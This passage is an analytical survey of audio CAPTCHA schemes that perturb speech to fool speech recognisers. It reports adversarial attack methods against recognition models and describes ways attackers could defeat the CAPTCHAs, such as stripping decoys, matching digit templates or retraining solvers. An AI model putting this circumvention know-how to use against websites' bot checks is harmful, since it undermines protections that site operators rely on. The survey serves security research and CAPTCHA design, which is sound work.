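Under a fixed noise limit, targeting more recognisers weakens the effect on each. In the linear approximation, splitting the noise energy evenly among four recognisers with unrelated gradients halves the effect on each, compared with targeting it alone. Restoring the full effect would take noise 6 dB louder, and listeners would have to hear the words through it. The loss is smaller if the recognisers share weaknesses, as those trained on the same recordings may do.

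## Yeehaw Junction: removing and clipping parts of the speech

aaeCAPTCHA lays computed noise over intact speech, so an attacker can try to clean the noise off. Yeehaw Junction, which Abdullah and colleagues posted in 2022 and presented at a security conference in 2023, damages the speech itself. It deletes the faintest frequencies in a recording, flattens the strongest ones, and then adds noise. Its aim also differs. Any wrong transcript counted as a success for aaeCAPTCHA, while Yeehaw Junction tries to make the recogniser return no text at all.

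An empty transcript protects a site better than a wrong one, because attackers can correct many wrong transcripts with a lookup table. An attacker who notices that a recogniser always returns "crown" for "two" can add that pair to the table, even though the words are unrelated.

### Twenty attacks on speech recognisers

Abdullah and colleagues examined 20 published attacks on speech recognisers to see whether a website could use any of them as a defence. Five produce sounds that people cannot hear and two produce speech that people cannot understand, so these seven are no use in a CAPTCHA. Two more query a model repeatedly to find its weak points, and they reduce sound quality. Ten compute a perturbation by optimisation, usually with access to the model's internals, as aaeCAPTCHA does. Only the remaining attack, Kenansville, produces intelligible speech without any knowledge of the model.

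To compare how well the attacks transfer, the researchers used two optimisation attacks and Kenansville to alter 1,000 audiobook recordings so that DeepSpeech would transcribe them wrongly. They sent the results to Google, IBM and Wit.ai, then counted the speech sounds they would have to change, add or delete to correct each transcript. The average was between 48 and 50 for Kenansville and between 3 and 25 for the optimisation attacks, which had often left something close to the original words.

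That comparison is slightly biased against the optimisation-based attacks. The researchers aimed them at particular false sentences, and such attacks are harder to transfer than ones meant to cause any error, as aaeCAPTCHA's are.

Kenansville comes from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Kenansville splits a recording into its frequencies, sets the weak ones to zero and rebuilds the sound. People barely notice the missing frequencies, but natural recordings never have completely empty frequencies, so a recogniser's training does not include them. A later CAPTCHA uses a variant named Kenan.

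This explanation also suggests that white noise could undo Kenansville, because it contains a little energy at every frequency and so fills the gaps. Abdullah and colleagues tested this on about 560 recordings of single words, letters and digits, with 230 different noise signals for each. They limited the distortion to what a second-generation mobile phone call introduces. Within that limit, Kenansville could mislead Google's recogniser on more than 90% of the recordings, but on only about half once the attacker added noise.

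### One slice of a vowel

Yeehaw Junction keeps Kenansville's first step and adds two more. The paper applies them to a recording of a whole word, but they are easier to follow on a 25-millisecond slice. At 16 kHz the slice has N = 400 samples, x₀ to x₃₉₉. The discrete Fourier transform turns them into frequency components:

F_k = Σ xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N)

The sum runs over all the samples, and i is the square root of −1. The magnitude |F_k| is the strength of component k. In this slice the components are 40 Hz apart and run from 0 to 8,000 Hz.

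Suppose the slice comes from the vowel in "hat". The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies, producing peaks called formants. In this vowel, the first two formants average 585 and 1,710 Hz. The table shows seven components, with invented strengths.

| Frequency | Original strength | After removing everything below 4 | After clipping at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 Hz | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 600 Hz (first formant) | 100 | 100 | 40 |
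| 1,160 Hz | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,720 Hz (second formant) | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 2,240 Hz | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3,400 Hz | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 Hz | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step, which the paper calls decimation, sets every component weaker than a threshold T_d to zero. Here T_d is 4. The second step, clipping, lowers every component above a ceiling T_c to that ceiling. The paper defines the ceiling as the strongest component minus a chosen amount α, so in this example T_c = 100 − 60 = 40. A lower ceiling clips more. (The paper's text sometimes treats a higher T_c as the harsher setting, which contradicts its own formula.)

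The inverse transform turns the altered components back into a sound wave. Finally, the method adds Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, to each sample. This refills the emptied frequencies, so the designer can check that the recording still works after an attacker does the same.

For that check, the site sends the recording to a recogniser it chooses. If the recogniser returns text, the site clips harder, and if it returns nothing, the site tries a gentler setting. Each trial halves the range of possible settings, so ten trials are enough to choose among 1,024. The site doesn't need the recogniser's gradients, and the signal processing takes a few milliseconds on a 2015 laptop.

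### Peaks in the right place

Listeners recognise a vowel mainly by the relative positions of its formants, whose exact frequencies vary from speaker to speaker. In "hat", the distance between the first two formants is about 1.9 times the frequency of the first. The strength of a peak mostly affects how loud the vowel sounds. After clipping at 40, both peaks in the table keep their frequencies and remain stronger than their neighbours, so the vowel should still be recognisable.

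If the ceiling is too low, a listener can no longer tell where the formants were. With a ceiling of 20, for example, the first five strengths become 20, 20, 12, 20 and 20, so the formants merge with the frequencies around them.

A speech recogniser typically groups the strengths into frequency bands, takes their logarithms and compresses the result into a short list of numbers. Flattening the peaks changes those numbers. In the example, the first formant drops from 18 dB to 10 dB above the dip between the formants, and the two formants end up at the same height. In a 2023 talk, Abdullah and colleagues argued more generally that this kind of processing leaves out much of human hearing, including the ability to follow one voice among many.

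The argument about formants is strongest for vowels. Consonants such as "s" and "f" spread their energy thinly over high frequencies, so a single threshold for a whole word is likely to remove more of them than of vowels. The researchers avoided letters that sound alike, such as "m" and "n", in their listening test.

### Where 4 × 10⁻⁵ comes from

The main security test used 560 recordings, ten of each of 20 words, 10 digits and 26 letters. The researchers made a version of each recording that gave an empty transcript on one commercial recogniser, then sent it to the other three. The table gives the share of empty transcripts. The last column is an estimate for a six-character string, assuming the attacker picks the most successful recogniser.

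| Recogniser used to make the recordings | Azure | Google | IBM | Wit.ai | Estimated machine success rate, six characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 100% | 93% | 97% | 81% | 0.005% |
| Google | 54% | 100% | 96% | 76% | 0.9% |
| Wit.ai | 43% | 76% | 97% | 100% | 3.4% |
| IBM | 31% | 82% | 100% | 64% | 11% |

The paper's headline figure comes from the first row. Wit.ai returned some text for 19% of the recordings made against Azure, and 0.19⁶ is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, which the paper gives as 4 × 10⁻⁵. At that rate, a bot would need more than 20,000 attempts on average to pass once.

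That pass rate was calculated, not measured on real six-character challenges. The calculation treats any text as a correct answer, which makes the estimate too high. But it also assumes that the six characters are independent, which probably makes the estimate too low because errors cluster. The only direct test of whole challenges used four Yeehaw Junction phrases from the listening study. Google's recogniser failed on all of them, but four phrases are too few to show much.

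The other rows show how much the result depends on sound quality. Azure was the hardest recogniser to stop from returning text, so the recordings made against it needed the most clipping and sounded the worst. Those made against IBM needed less clipping and sounded better, but Azure returned text for 69% of them.

### An attacker who trains on the damage

Abdullah and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the algorithm. They altered all 72,800 of their recordings and trained small neural networks to recognise the words, letters and digits, giving each network the exact start and end of every sound. The best network identified 51% of single sounds. At that rate, it would solve a six-character CAPTCHA about 1.8% of the time (0.51⁶), which is above the 1% at which the researchers considered a CAPTCHA broken. MTCaptcha, one of the services they surveyed, used only four characters,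 which would raise the rate to about 7%.

Removing more of the weak frequencies cut the network's accuracy to 41% per character, or 0.5% for all six characters. That would meet the 1% standard, but people would also have to be able to understand the harsher version.

This solver was also weak. It identified 85% of undamaged sounds correctly, so it would have passed only 38% of clean six-character strings. The researchers chose small networks because earlier work suggested that large general-purpose recognisers are easier to mislead, but retraining made such recognisers much better at solving aaeCAPTCHA. The 51% is therefore better read as a minimum for what a trained attacker could achieve.

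### Catching attackers at the speech service

The paper's abstract also gives a 1.77 × 10⁻⁴ probability of "evasion", meaning that an attacker escapes detection by a commercial speech service, not that a bot passes the CAPTCHA. The service's owner might want to block people who use it to solve CAPTCHAs, but an empty transcript by itself is weak evidence of this because ordinary noise also produces one.

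The detector therefore uses the activations, the numbers that each layer of the recogniser produces while processing a sound. Random noise gives activations that cluster around a centre. Yeehaw Junction recordings keep some of the structure of speech, and their activations lie farther out. The service would flag a recording if its transcript were empty and its activations lay beyond a set distance from the centre.

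In a test with DeepSpeech, the detector caught 89% of the altered recordings, and 89% of the recordings it flagged were CAPTCHAs. An attacker who submits six characters separately must evade detection six times, which has a probability of 0.11⁶, or 1.77 × 10⁻⁶. The body of the 2022 version by Abdullah and colleagues correctly gives this as 1.77 × 10⁻⁴ percent, but the abstract drops the percent sign, which makes evasion look a hundred times more likely than the calculation implies. The detector does not affect an attacker who runs a recogniser privately.

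### What the WaveGuard test measured

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for protecting voice assistants from perturbed commands. The tool transcribes a recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. The transformation usually leaves ordinary speech recognisable but often removes the effect of a computed perturbation. A recogniser transcribed one altered recording as "hey google", but after most of the transformations it returned the original words, "this is no place for you".

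WaveGuard has five such transformations. Three are rounding, resampling and filtering, which Hossen and Hei also tried on aaeCAPTCHA. The other two rebuild the speech from compressed descriptions, one based on the loudness in each frequency band and the other on a model of the vocal tract.

Abdullah and colleagues tested whether the transformations could clean Yeehaw Junction recordings. They altered 1,000 recordings of single sounds to make a recogniser with WaveGuard attached return nothing, then counted those that still produced some text. Rounding recovered text from 17.1% of them, filtering from 1%, and each of the other three from 0.4% or less. The 99% success rate in the abstract therefore holds for four of the five transformations. Single sounds resisted rounding only 83% of the time, but the estimated chance of recovering all six characters is 0.0025%.

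This is weaker evidence than "breaking" a leading defence suggests. WaveGuard is mainly meant to detect perturbed audio, and its inventors tested it only on computed perturbations. Rounding can remove a small added signal, but it cannot restore the height of a clipped peak. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that success against WaveGuard does not imply success against other defences. They also knew the transformations in advance, which the operator of a real site would not.

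All these security figures are out of date, because they describe commercial recognisers from 2022 or earlier and small networks trained for the study. In November 2026, Bao and colleagues used audio-language models to attack nine older schemes, including a rebuilt Yeehaw Junction, and their best attacks passed at least 45% of the challenges from each scheme.

### Sounding clear and being typed correctly

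Researchers can judge intelligibility by measuring distortion, by asking listeners how clear a recording sounds, or by having them type what they hear. A website grades only the typed answer. The other measures can mislead, especially if the listener already knows the words, which makes them easier to hear. Abdullah and colleagues checked their WaveGuard-resistant recordings with manual listening tests but reported no scores from those tests. They rejected Kenansville partly because of a distortion measure that they call a poor guide to what people understand.

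For their main comparison, they collected typed answers from 201 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, aged 18 to 55. They do not report whether any of the workers were blind or used a screen reader. Each worker transcribed three phrases of three or four words: one from Yeehaw Junction, one from reCAPTCHA, and one from a version of Kenansville strong enough to withstand added noise. The study used four recordings of each type.

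| Scheme | Average word errors per phrase | Standard deviation | Average plays | Estimated share typed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeehaw Junction | 1.21 | 1.69 | 2 | 57–65% |
| reCAPTCHA | 1.50 | 1.49 | 2 | 24–50% |
| Kenansville, strengthened | 3.09 | 1.45 | 3 | 5–17% |

"Comparatively intelligible" in the abstract therefore means that people made fewer errors than on reCAPTCHA, which was itself hard to understand. The difference of 0.29 words per phrase was statistically significant, but listeners still got about a third of the words wrong with Yeehaw Junction. In the 2023 talk, the researchers labelled these averages "User Error Rate", so 1.21 wrong words per phrase is easy to misread as a 1.21% failure rate.

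The paper does not report how many phrases people typed perfectly, but the averages and standard deviations let us bound the number. Let X be the number of errors in an answer, and assume that it never exceeds four. For Yeehaw Junction, X has an average of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.69, so the average of X(4 − X) is 4 × 1.21 − (1.69² + 1.21²), or 0.52. X(4 − X) is 0 for answers with no errors or four errors and at least 3 for all others, so at most 17% of answers had one to three errors. The rest were either perfect or had four errors. Given the average of 1.21 errors, between 57% and 65% of answers were perfect.

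Between 17% and 26% of answers must then have had four errors. The study used only four recordings, so a single bad one could explain most of these failures.

On a site that accepts no mistakes, more than a third of people would fail on the first try. This rate cannot be compared with the 4 × 10⁻⁵ to measure the gap between people and machines, because people typed short phrases, while the security figure is for six separate characters. If the trained network recognised 51% of the words in a phrase, it would pass 13% of three-word phrases and 7% of four-word ones. The paper also does not specify whether people heard the heavily clipped recordings made against Azure, on which the security figure depends, or less heavily clipped ones.

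Bao and colleagues later collected 50 sets of typed answers and satisfaction ratings, in which 24% of people passed the rebuilt Yeehaw Junction. Satisfaction is not the same as clarity, but the results show that people can rate a scheme higher even when fewer of them pass it. One scheme that 38% of listeners passed scored 1.50 out of 5 for satisfaction, while another that only 6% passed scored 1.70.

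## AdvCAPTCHA: three perturbations tested with sighted and blind listeners

The listening tests for aaeCAPTCHA and Yeehaw Junction used online workers, and neither study reported whether any of them were blind. *AdvCAPTCHA* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) ran the same test with 121 sighted and 11 blind people. It also let listeners pass with some digits wrong, and measured how much each allowed mistake helped people and how much it helped bots.

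AdvCAPTCHA is a set of three designs, named Kenan, Devil and Volcano, which the study compares with a noisy baseline. In all four, the listener types six spoken digits. The digits come from Google's text-to-speech service, in twenty synthetic voices. Each clip opens with a second of silence, has 1.25-second gaps between digits and lasts 10 to 12 seconds. The baseline imitates Securimage, an open-source CAPTCHA program. It varies the pitch and speed of the digits and plays them over random noise such as traffic, car horns and children.

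### Kenan and Devil

Kenan applies the Kenansville method to single digits, deleting weak frequencies until a commercial recogniser gets the digit wrong. According to *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, the search takes fewer than 15 queries per recording.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) found that Kenansville barely raised the word error rate until the distortion was within 20 dB of the speech, when it was easy to hear. The paper suggests that the method may work best on recordings that are already difficult for recognisers.

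Devil instead adds computed noise, using a method from *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on attacking commercial speech-recognition devices. Designers cannot compute noise directly against a commercial service because they have no access to its gradients. They therefore send it recordings and train a local model on the transcripts it returns. They compute noise against this local model and test the noisy digit on the real service. If the service still recognizes the digit, the program makes the noise stronger and tries again. A further step shapes the noise so that people are less likely to notice it.

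Both designs depend on noise made for one speech recogniser also fooling others. Lee and colleagues aimed the final version of Kenan at Google's model for phone calls, which then got 86% of the digits wrong, while Microsoft's Azure got only 35% wrong. When they aimed Kenan at Azure instead, Azure's error rate rose to 51%, but the Google model's fell to 33%. With either version, an attacker could find a service that recognised about two-thirds of the digits.

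### Volcano's quiet decoys

Volcano puts two digits in each position. One is for people and the other is a decoy for machines.

To make the digit meant for people, the program cuts a recording into short windows and removes weak frequencies until a recogniser returns no text. The windows let it remove different frequencies at different moments. The decoy is an undamaged digit played very quietly. The program finds the lowest volume at which a recogniser still transcribes the decoy correctly, then discards any decoys that are still comparatively loud.

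The program lowers the decoy's volume by replacing its first two samples with a very large positive value and an equally large negative one, then rescaling the recording to a fixed maximum. For example, if the digit peaks at 10,000, the new samples are ±1,000,000, and the maximum is 10,000, rescaling divides everything by 100. The digit then peaks at 100, which is 40 dB quieter, while the two new samples are at the maximum of 10,000.

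A recogniser can cope with quieter speech because lowering the volume divides every sample by the same number, which leaves the pattern of the speech intact. If the recogniser takes logarithms of the sound's strength, the division becomes subtraction of a constant. *Moonshine* (2024) compared two recognisers across a range of volumes. Moonshine Base made fewer errors than Whisper over most of the range, and fell behind only when the speech was more than 40 dB quieter than the original. A person at a laptop hears little or nothing at that level, especially if there are other sounds in the room.

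If someone hears "3" followed by a nearly silent decoy "5", they should type 3. A recogniser may return nothing for the 3 and transcribe the 5. A bot that types the 5 gets that digit wrong and gives the site evidence that it is a machine. The site flags a failed answer as automated if it contains at least four of the six decoys. Lee and colleagues also tried distorting the decoys so that only machines could recognise them, but quiet digits worked on more recognisers.

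### From digit errors to a pass rate

Lee and colleagues tested the designs on five commercial recognisers in May 2021: two Google models, Azure, IBM and Wit.ai. They submitted each digit separately and converted transcripts that sounded like a digit into that digit, such as "for" into 4. They also combined the five services by majority vote, much as *unCaptcha* had done, and guessed at random when the vote was tied or produced no digit.

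They did not run the attack on whole clips. Instead, they calculated a pass rate from the digit error rate, *e*, the share of single digits the attacker gets wrong. The passing threshold, T, is the number of digits out of six that an answer needs. If errors are independent, the probability of passing is

P(T) = Σ C(6, t) · (1 − e)^t · e^(6−t), summed over t from T to 6

Here C(6, t) is the number of ways to choose which t of the six digits are right. There is one way to get all six right and six ways to get exactly five right.

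On the baseline, the combined services got 5.75% of digits wrong. At T = 6, where all six digits must be correct, they would pass 70.1% of the time (0.9425⁶).

On Kenan, the bots got 35% of digits wrong. At T = 6, their pass rate is 0.65⁶, or 7.5%. Lowering T to 5 adds the cases with exactly one mistake, 6 × 0.65⁵ × 0.35, or 24.4%, which raises the pass rate to 31.9%, about four times as high.

Lee and colleagues expect real attacks to succeed less often than estimated, because they assumed that a bot could cut the clip into digits perfectly. With 1.25 seconds between digits, though, cutting should be fairly easy, at least in the designs without loud background noise. Assuming that errors are independent probably understates the attacks' success at T = 6, since errors cluster.

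### Choosing how many mistakes to allow

A lower threshold helps people pass too. The table compares the share of people who passed at each threshold with the calculated pass rate of the combined services. The human figures pool the sighted and blind listeners.

| Digits required (T) | Baseline: people / machines | Kenan: people / machines | Devil: people / machines | Volcano: people / machines |
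|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 0.2% |
| 4 | 100% / 99.7% | 97% / 65% | 100% / 99% | 81% / 0.01% |
| 5 | 97% / 96% | 90% / 32% | 95% / 93% | 61% / under 0.01% |
| 6 | 90% / 70% | 60% / 7.5% | 79% / 61% | 25% / under 0.01% |

Lee and colleagues plotted these pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to judge a test that sorts things into two classes. The horizontal axis shows the machine success rate, the vertical axis shows the human success rate, and each threshold gives one point. A perfect CAPTCHA would have a point in the upper left corner, where every person and no bot passes. On the diagonal from lower left to upper right, people and bots pass equally often, so the test does no better than admitting visitors at random.

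Against the combined services, the curves for the baseline and Devil stay close to that diagonal. People identified about 98% of the baseline's digits and the services 94%. For Devil, the figures were 96% and 92%. A lead of less than four points per digit is too small for any threshold to separate people from the services well. With Kenan, the lead was 26 points, with people at 91% and the services at 65%.

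Lee and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest gap between human and machine success rates. For Kenan, that is T = 5, where the gap is 58 points. Raising the threshold to 6 lowers the machine rate from 31.9% to 7.5%, but it also lowers the human rate from 90% to 60%, so the gap shrinks to about 53 points.

That rule considers only a single attempt, and most sites allow several. If a visitor had three independent tries, 99.9% of people and 68% of bots would pass at least once at T = 5, compared with 94% of people and 21% of bots at T = 6. The gap between people and bots would be 32 points at T = 5 and 73 at T = 6, so T = 6 would now be the better choice. Assuming independence makes the stricter setting look better than it is, since the same people tend to fail each time. Even so, the best T depends on how many retries a site allows.

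### What sighted and blind listeners made of the clips

The sighted participants had a mean age of 26 and came mainly from a university's online forums and a Facebook group. The blind participants had a mean age of 29 and all used screen readers. Seven had been blind from birth. Lee and colleagues ran their sessions over video calls that lasted about 50 minutes and included an interview. Everyone attempted three clips of each design, then rated that design from 1 to 5 for satisfaction and ease.

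In each cell below, the first figure is for sighted listeners and the second for blind ones.

| Design and threshold | Passed | Average time | Satisfaction | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, T = 6 | 89.8% / 91.7% | 16.1 s / 19.7 s | 3.55 / 3.42 | 3.83 / 3.83 |
| Kenan, T = 5 | 89.5% / 97.2% | 19.9 s / 30.5 s | 3.01 / 2.33 | 2.99 / 2.75 |
| Devil, T = 5 | 95.3% / 97.2% | 17.0 s / 22.4 s | 3.44 / 3.58 | 3.60 / 4.00 |
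| Volcano, T = 3 | 90.1% / 97.2% | 22.7 s / 33.0 s | 2.12 / 1.92 | 2.16 / 2.25 |

The pass rates look alike mainly because the thresholds differ. Lee and colleagues report that sighted people were significantly more accurate on Devil than on the baseline, but Devil allowed one mistake and the baseline allowed none. When both require all six digits, sighted people passed Devil 79% of the time and the baseline 90%, while blind listeners passed Devil 81% of the time and the baseline 92%.

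This also affects the study's main security claim for Devil. The introduction compares a machine success rate of 61% for Devil with 70% for the baseline, which is a fair comparison at T = 6. But the 95% human success rate is for T = 5, where machines pass 92.5% of the time, so a site cannot get the 61% machine rate and the 95% human rate at the same T.

Volcano's pass rate depended most on its threshold. At T = 3, 91% of all attempts passed, but only 25% had all six digits right. When Bao and colleagues rebuilt the design in 2026, 6% of listeners passed.

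The ratings are a better guide to how the designs compare for listeners. Both groups put Volcano last by a wide margin. Eighteen sighted people called its noise ear-piercing or uncomfortable, and five blind listeners complained of sudden high-frequency peaks. The two full-strength samples at the start of each decoy could explain these complaints, since a sudden jump in amplitude sounds like a click. Eight blind listeners also said the distortion made digits such as 6 and 3 hard to tell apart.

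Kenan's main problem was clarity. Ten of the 11 blind listeners called its digits unclear, even though their average squared difference from the originals, a common measure of distortion, was less than a thirtieth of the baseline's. This is another sign that distortion measures are a poor guide to what people understand.

Sighted listeners rated the baseline slightly above Devil, while blind listeners put Devil first. Eight of the blind listeners praised Devil's background noise as subtle or steady. Lee and colleagues suggest that the baseline's traffic and voices were especially distracting for people who rely on hearing to use a computer.

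Blind listeners' preference for Devil over the baseline is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The published averages fit 12 blind participants rather than 11. A satisfaction score of 3.58, for example, is 43 points divided by 12, and no whole number divided by 11 gives that figure. If there were 12 participants, Devil led the baseline in satisfaction by only two points, 43 to 41, and the designs would have tied if one listener had rated Devil two points lower. The rankings were also close, with six people ranking Devil first and five the baseline. Among sighted listeners, the differences between the two designs in satisfaction and ease were not statistically significant.

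Blind listeners took longer than sighted ones on every design, by 4 seconds on the baseline, 5 on Devil and 10 or more on Kenan and Volcano. Lee and colleagues attribute this to navigating with a screen reader, but navigation alone should add about the same time to each clip. The harder designs probably also made blind listeners replay clips or hesitate over their answers.

The similar pass rates don't show that blind people generally do as well as sighted people on audio CAPTCHAs. The blind listeners in this study were young, confident with spoken English digits and used to audio CAPTCHAs. They also used a test page that the researchers had made compatible with screen readers, which was easier to use than many real sites.

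### Attackers that could not solve the baseline

A site can choose its threshold for one attacker, but it does not know which attacker it will face. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a single threshold that worked across all the attackers they had tested, including two they had trained themselves.

Both versions started from DeepSpeech 2. The "black-box" version trained further on clean digits from Google's text-to-speech service. The "white-box" version trained on about an hour of AdvCAPTCHA clips and seven hours of other spoken commands.

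Neither was a serious threat even to the baseline, which used ordinary noise. They got about two-thirds of its digits wrong and would have passed it only 0.15% and 0.11% of the time, while the combined commercial services would have passed it 70% of the time. Training on baseline samples made the solver slightly worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the noise was too random to learn from. But Decaptcha had learned to solve several noisy schemes from a few hundred labelled clips, so the solver may well have been the problem.

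This matters for the claim that Devil was "close to a perfect CAPTCHA" against well-resourced attackers. The black-box model got 89.5% of Devil's digits wrong, and random guessing would get 90% wrong, so the model had in effect stopped recognising speech. Attackers the study calls low-resourced, who sent the same digits to commercial services, got 92% of them right.

The two self-trained models also carry two-thirds of the weight in the study's overall result, because Lee and colleagues averaged the pass rates of the commercial services, then averaged that figure with the pass rates of the black-box and white-box models. But a real attacker would use the solver that works best. The next table shows how much difference this makes at the thresholds the study recommends.

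| Design | T | People passed | Best attack in the study | Gap against the best attack | Overall gap in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 90% | 70.1%, combined services | 20 points | 79 points |
| Kenan | 5 | 90% | 31.9%, combined services | 58 points | 84 points |
| Devil | 5 | 95% | 92.5%, combined services | 3 points | 79 points |
| Volcano | 3 | 91% | 5.6%, white-box model | 85 points | 87 points |

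Devil changes the most. Averaging makes it look as good as the baseline, but at its recommended threshold it barely separates people from the combined services, with a gap of about 3 points. Lee and colleagues found nearly the same average gap in cross-validation, where they chose the threshold without using results from the combined services and then tested it on them.

Some of the published gaps appear to be wrong. At T = 6, Lee and colleagues report a gap against the combined services of 0.10 for the baseline and 0.15 for Devil, and conclude that Devil does better. But their pass rates give 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for the baseline and 0.79 − 0.61 = 0.18 for Devil, so the baseline has the larger gap. They also report a gap of 0.26 for the baseline against Google's phone-call model, but their pass rates give 0.36. The published gaps may come from an earlier set of measurements.

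Whichever figures are right, software solved Devil about as easily as the baseline. Devil had much less audible noise, so a site that already uses a noisy digit CAPTCHA could switch to it to make the clips more pleasant, but the site would not gain much protection.

The attack results were also nearly three years old when the study appeared in February 2024, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may be weaker against newer recognisers. Ding and colleagues' January 2026 study did not test AdvCAPTCHA, but one of its solvers used GPT-4o-Transcript, which OpenAI says makes fewer errors than the original Whisper models. An attacker today could therefore solve these clips at least as often as the best rates in the table.

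An attacker might also identify the digits without speech recognition, by comparing each one with clean recordings of the same synthetic voices. Twenty voices reading ten digits make only 200 clean recordings, which anyone can generate from the same Google service, and Devil and Kenan change the waveform very little. *unCaptcha* had already used this method on reCAPTCHA's reused digits, but Lee and colleagues did not test it. A site could make matching harder by varying the voices more.

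### Guessing beats the speech services on Volcano

Volcano's most striking result is that the combined services would pass it only 0.22% of the time. That is less than a bot would achieve by typing six digits at random. Each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, and with T = 3 the formula gives

20 × 0.1³ × 0.9³ + 15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ = 1.6%

The decoys make the services return wrong digits with confidence, which pushes their accuracy below chance. The combined services got only 5% of Volcano's digits right. An attacker who noticed this could guess at random and pass about seven times as often as the services, or use the white-box model and pass 5.6% of the time. The 5.6% is the rate to compare with the 91% for people.

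Choosing a threshold from one attacker's results can leave a site open to random guessing. Lee and colleagues found that Volcano's gap against the combined services alone was largest at T = 2. A site using that threshold would stop speech recognisers but admit 11% of bots that guess at random without playing the clip.

A stricter threshold looks more useful. At T = 4, the white-box model's calculated pass rate falls from 5.6% to 0.7%, below the 1% that some studies use to define a break, and random guessing falls to 0.13%. However, only 81% of people pass, down from 91%. Maximising the gap between human and bot pass rates favours T = 3, because moving to T = 4 lowers the human rate by ten points and the bot rate by only five, even though the bot would need more than seven times as many attempts.

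The decoys give a site a second way to catch bots. The table shows how often each kind of visitor would give an answer that fails and contains at least four decoys.

| Visitor | Flagged as a machine |
|---|---|
| Combined services | 98.8% |
| Azure | 62.7% |
| Google, default model | 58.6% |
| Google, phone-call model | 32.5% |
| IBM | 11.2% |
| Sighted people | 5.2% |
| Black-box model | 2.0% |
| White-box model | 1.7% |
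| Wit.ai | 1.2% |

Lee and colleagues argue that the design works against any attacker, because good recognisers are flagged when they transcribe the decoys and poor ones fail anyway. This describes the commercial services fairly well, but the white-box model, which passed most often, was flagged less often than people were. A site that blocked every flagged visitor would therefore block people more often than the attacker most likely to get through. A bot that guesses at random would be flagged about 0.1% of the time.

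The 5.2% is 19 of the sighted listeners' 363 attempts. In 15 of those 19, the listener typed all six decoys, which is too many to be a coincidence. Twelve people also said that hearing digits at two volumes was confusing. Some listeners could evidently hear the decoys, perhaps because they wore headphones or had turned the sound up. Anyone who raises the volume to make out the distorted digits also makes the decoys easier to hear. In more than half of the sighted listeners' failures on Volcano, the site classed the listener as a machine.

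An attacker who knows about the decoys has simple ways to avoid them. A program can silence everything below a chosen volume, or use the full-strength samples to find where each decoy begins and cut it out. Either method would leave the digits meant for people, which the designers had damaged until a 2021 version of Azure returned nothing. The attacker would still have to recognise those digits, but could try newer recognisers on them without being flagged. Lee and colleagues tested neither method.

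## IllusionAudio and nonsense words: speech that only people are meant to decode

The perturbations in aaeCAPTCHA and AdvCAPTCHA exploit errors in particular recognisers, so a better recogniser can overcome them. Other designers relied on people's ability to use their knowledge of a language to fill in missing sounds and ignore sounds that are not words. They hoped this would be hard for software, whichever model it used.

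### Real words among invented ones

Hendrik Meutzner and colleagues first published such a design in 2015 and developed it in *Toward Improved Audio CAPTCHAs Based on Auditory Perception and Language Understanding* (2016). The clip mixes real words with nonsense that sounds like speech, and the listener types only the real words. For example, the answer to a clip containing "garden, flimp, river, grost, table" would be "garden river table".

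Someone who knows English can tell at once that "flimp" isn't a word. A speech recogniser has more trouble because real words and nonsense words have very similar patterns of frequency over time. If it can return only words from its vocabulary, it may transcribe "flimp" as "limp".

According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Distinguishing man and machine on the Internet* (2016), people passed the new CAPTCHA 60% of the time and machines 14%. On a large search engine's audio CAPTCHA, people passed 24% of the time and machines 63%. This was probably Google's reCAPTCHA, since the 2016 paper used it as its baseline. The new design was therefore much better than the deployed one, but people still failed it 40% of the time, and a bot needed only about seven attempts per pass.

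Meutzner tested people in a laboratory and on a crowdsourcing platform. He noted that people in the laboratory often concentrate better and have better equipment. Ruhr-Universität Bochum gives no separate rates for the two settings, so the rate for ordinary visitors could be below 60%.

An attacker can also look for the nonsense words simply by checking confidence scores. Some recognisers score each word, as IBM's did for reCAPGen, and invented words should tend to score low. Audio-language models can learn the rule from a single example. When Bao and colleagues rebuilt the scheme in 2026, showing the models one solved challenge raised the best machine success rate from 27% to 62%, while only 38% of native English speakers passed.

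The task is harder still for people who speak English as a second language, because it tests their vocabulary as well as their hearing. Someone who has never learned "thimble" can't tell it from an invented word. A listener who knows 95% of the words a site uses would know all five real words in a clip only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even if they heard every word clearly. Using only very common words would help, but the shorter list would also give a recogniser fewer possibilities to choose from.

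*A non-speech audio CAPTCHA based on acoustic event detection and classification* (Meutzner and Kolossa, 2016) notes that distorted speech is difficult for untrained and non-native listeners, and proposes a test without speech. *I Can't hear this because I am human* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2018) adds speech that only software can understand, so a correct transcript exposes a bot. Volcano's quiet decoys later exposed bots in much the same way.

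### Three tones in place of a voice

Sine-wave speech removes nearly everything from a recording except the movement of its formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth. A program measures the frequency and strength of each formant in short overlapping windows, then replaces each formant with a pure tone that follows it:

s(t) = a₁(t) · sin φ₁(t) + a₂(t) · sin φ₂(t) + a₃(t) · sin φ₃(t)

Here a₁(t) is the strength of the first formant at time t, and φ₁(t) advances at a rate set by that formant's frequency. The other two terms do the same for the second and third formants. The tones glide to new frequencies as the mouth moves. The signal lacks the buzz of the vocal cords and most of the hiss of consonants such as "s".

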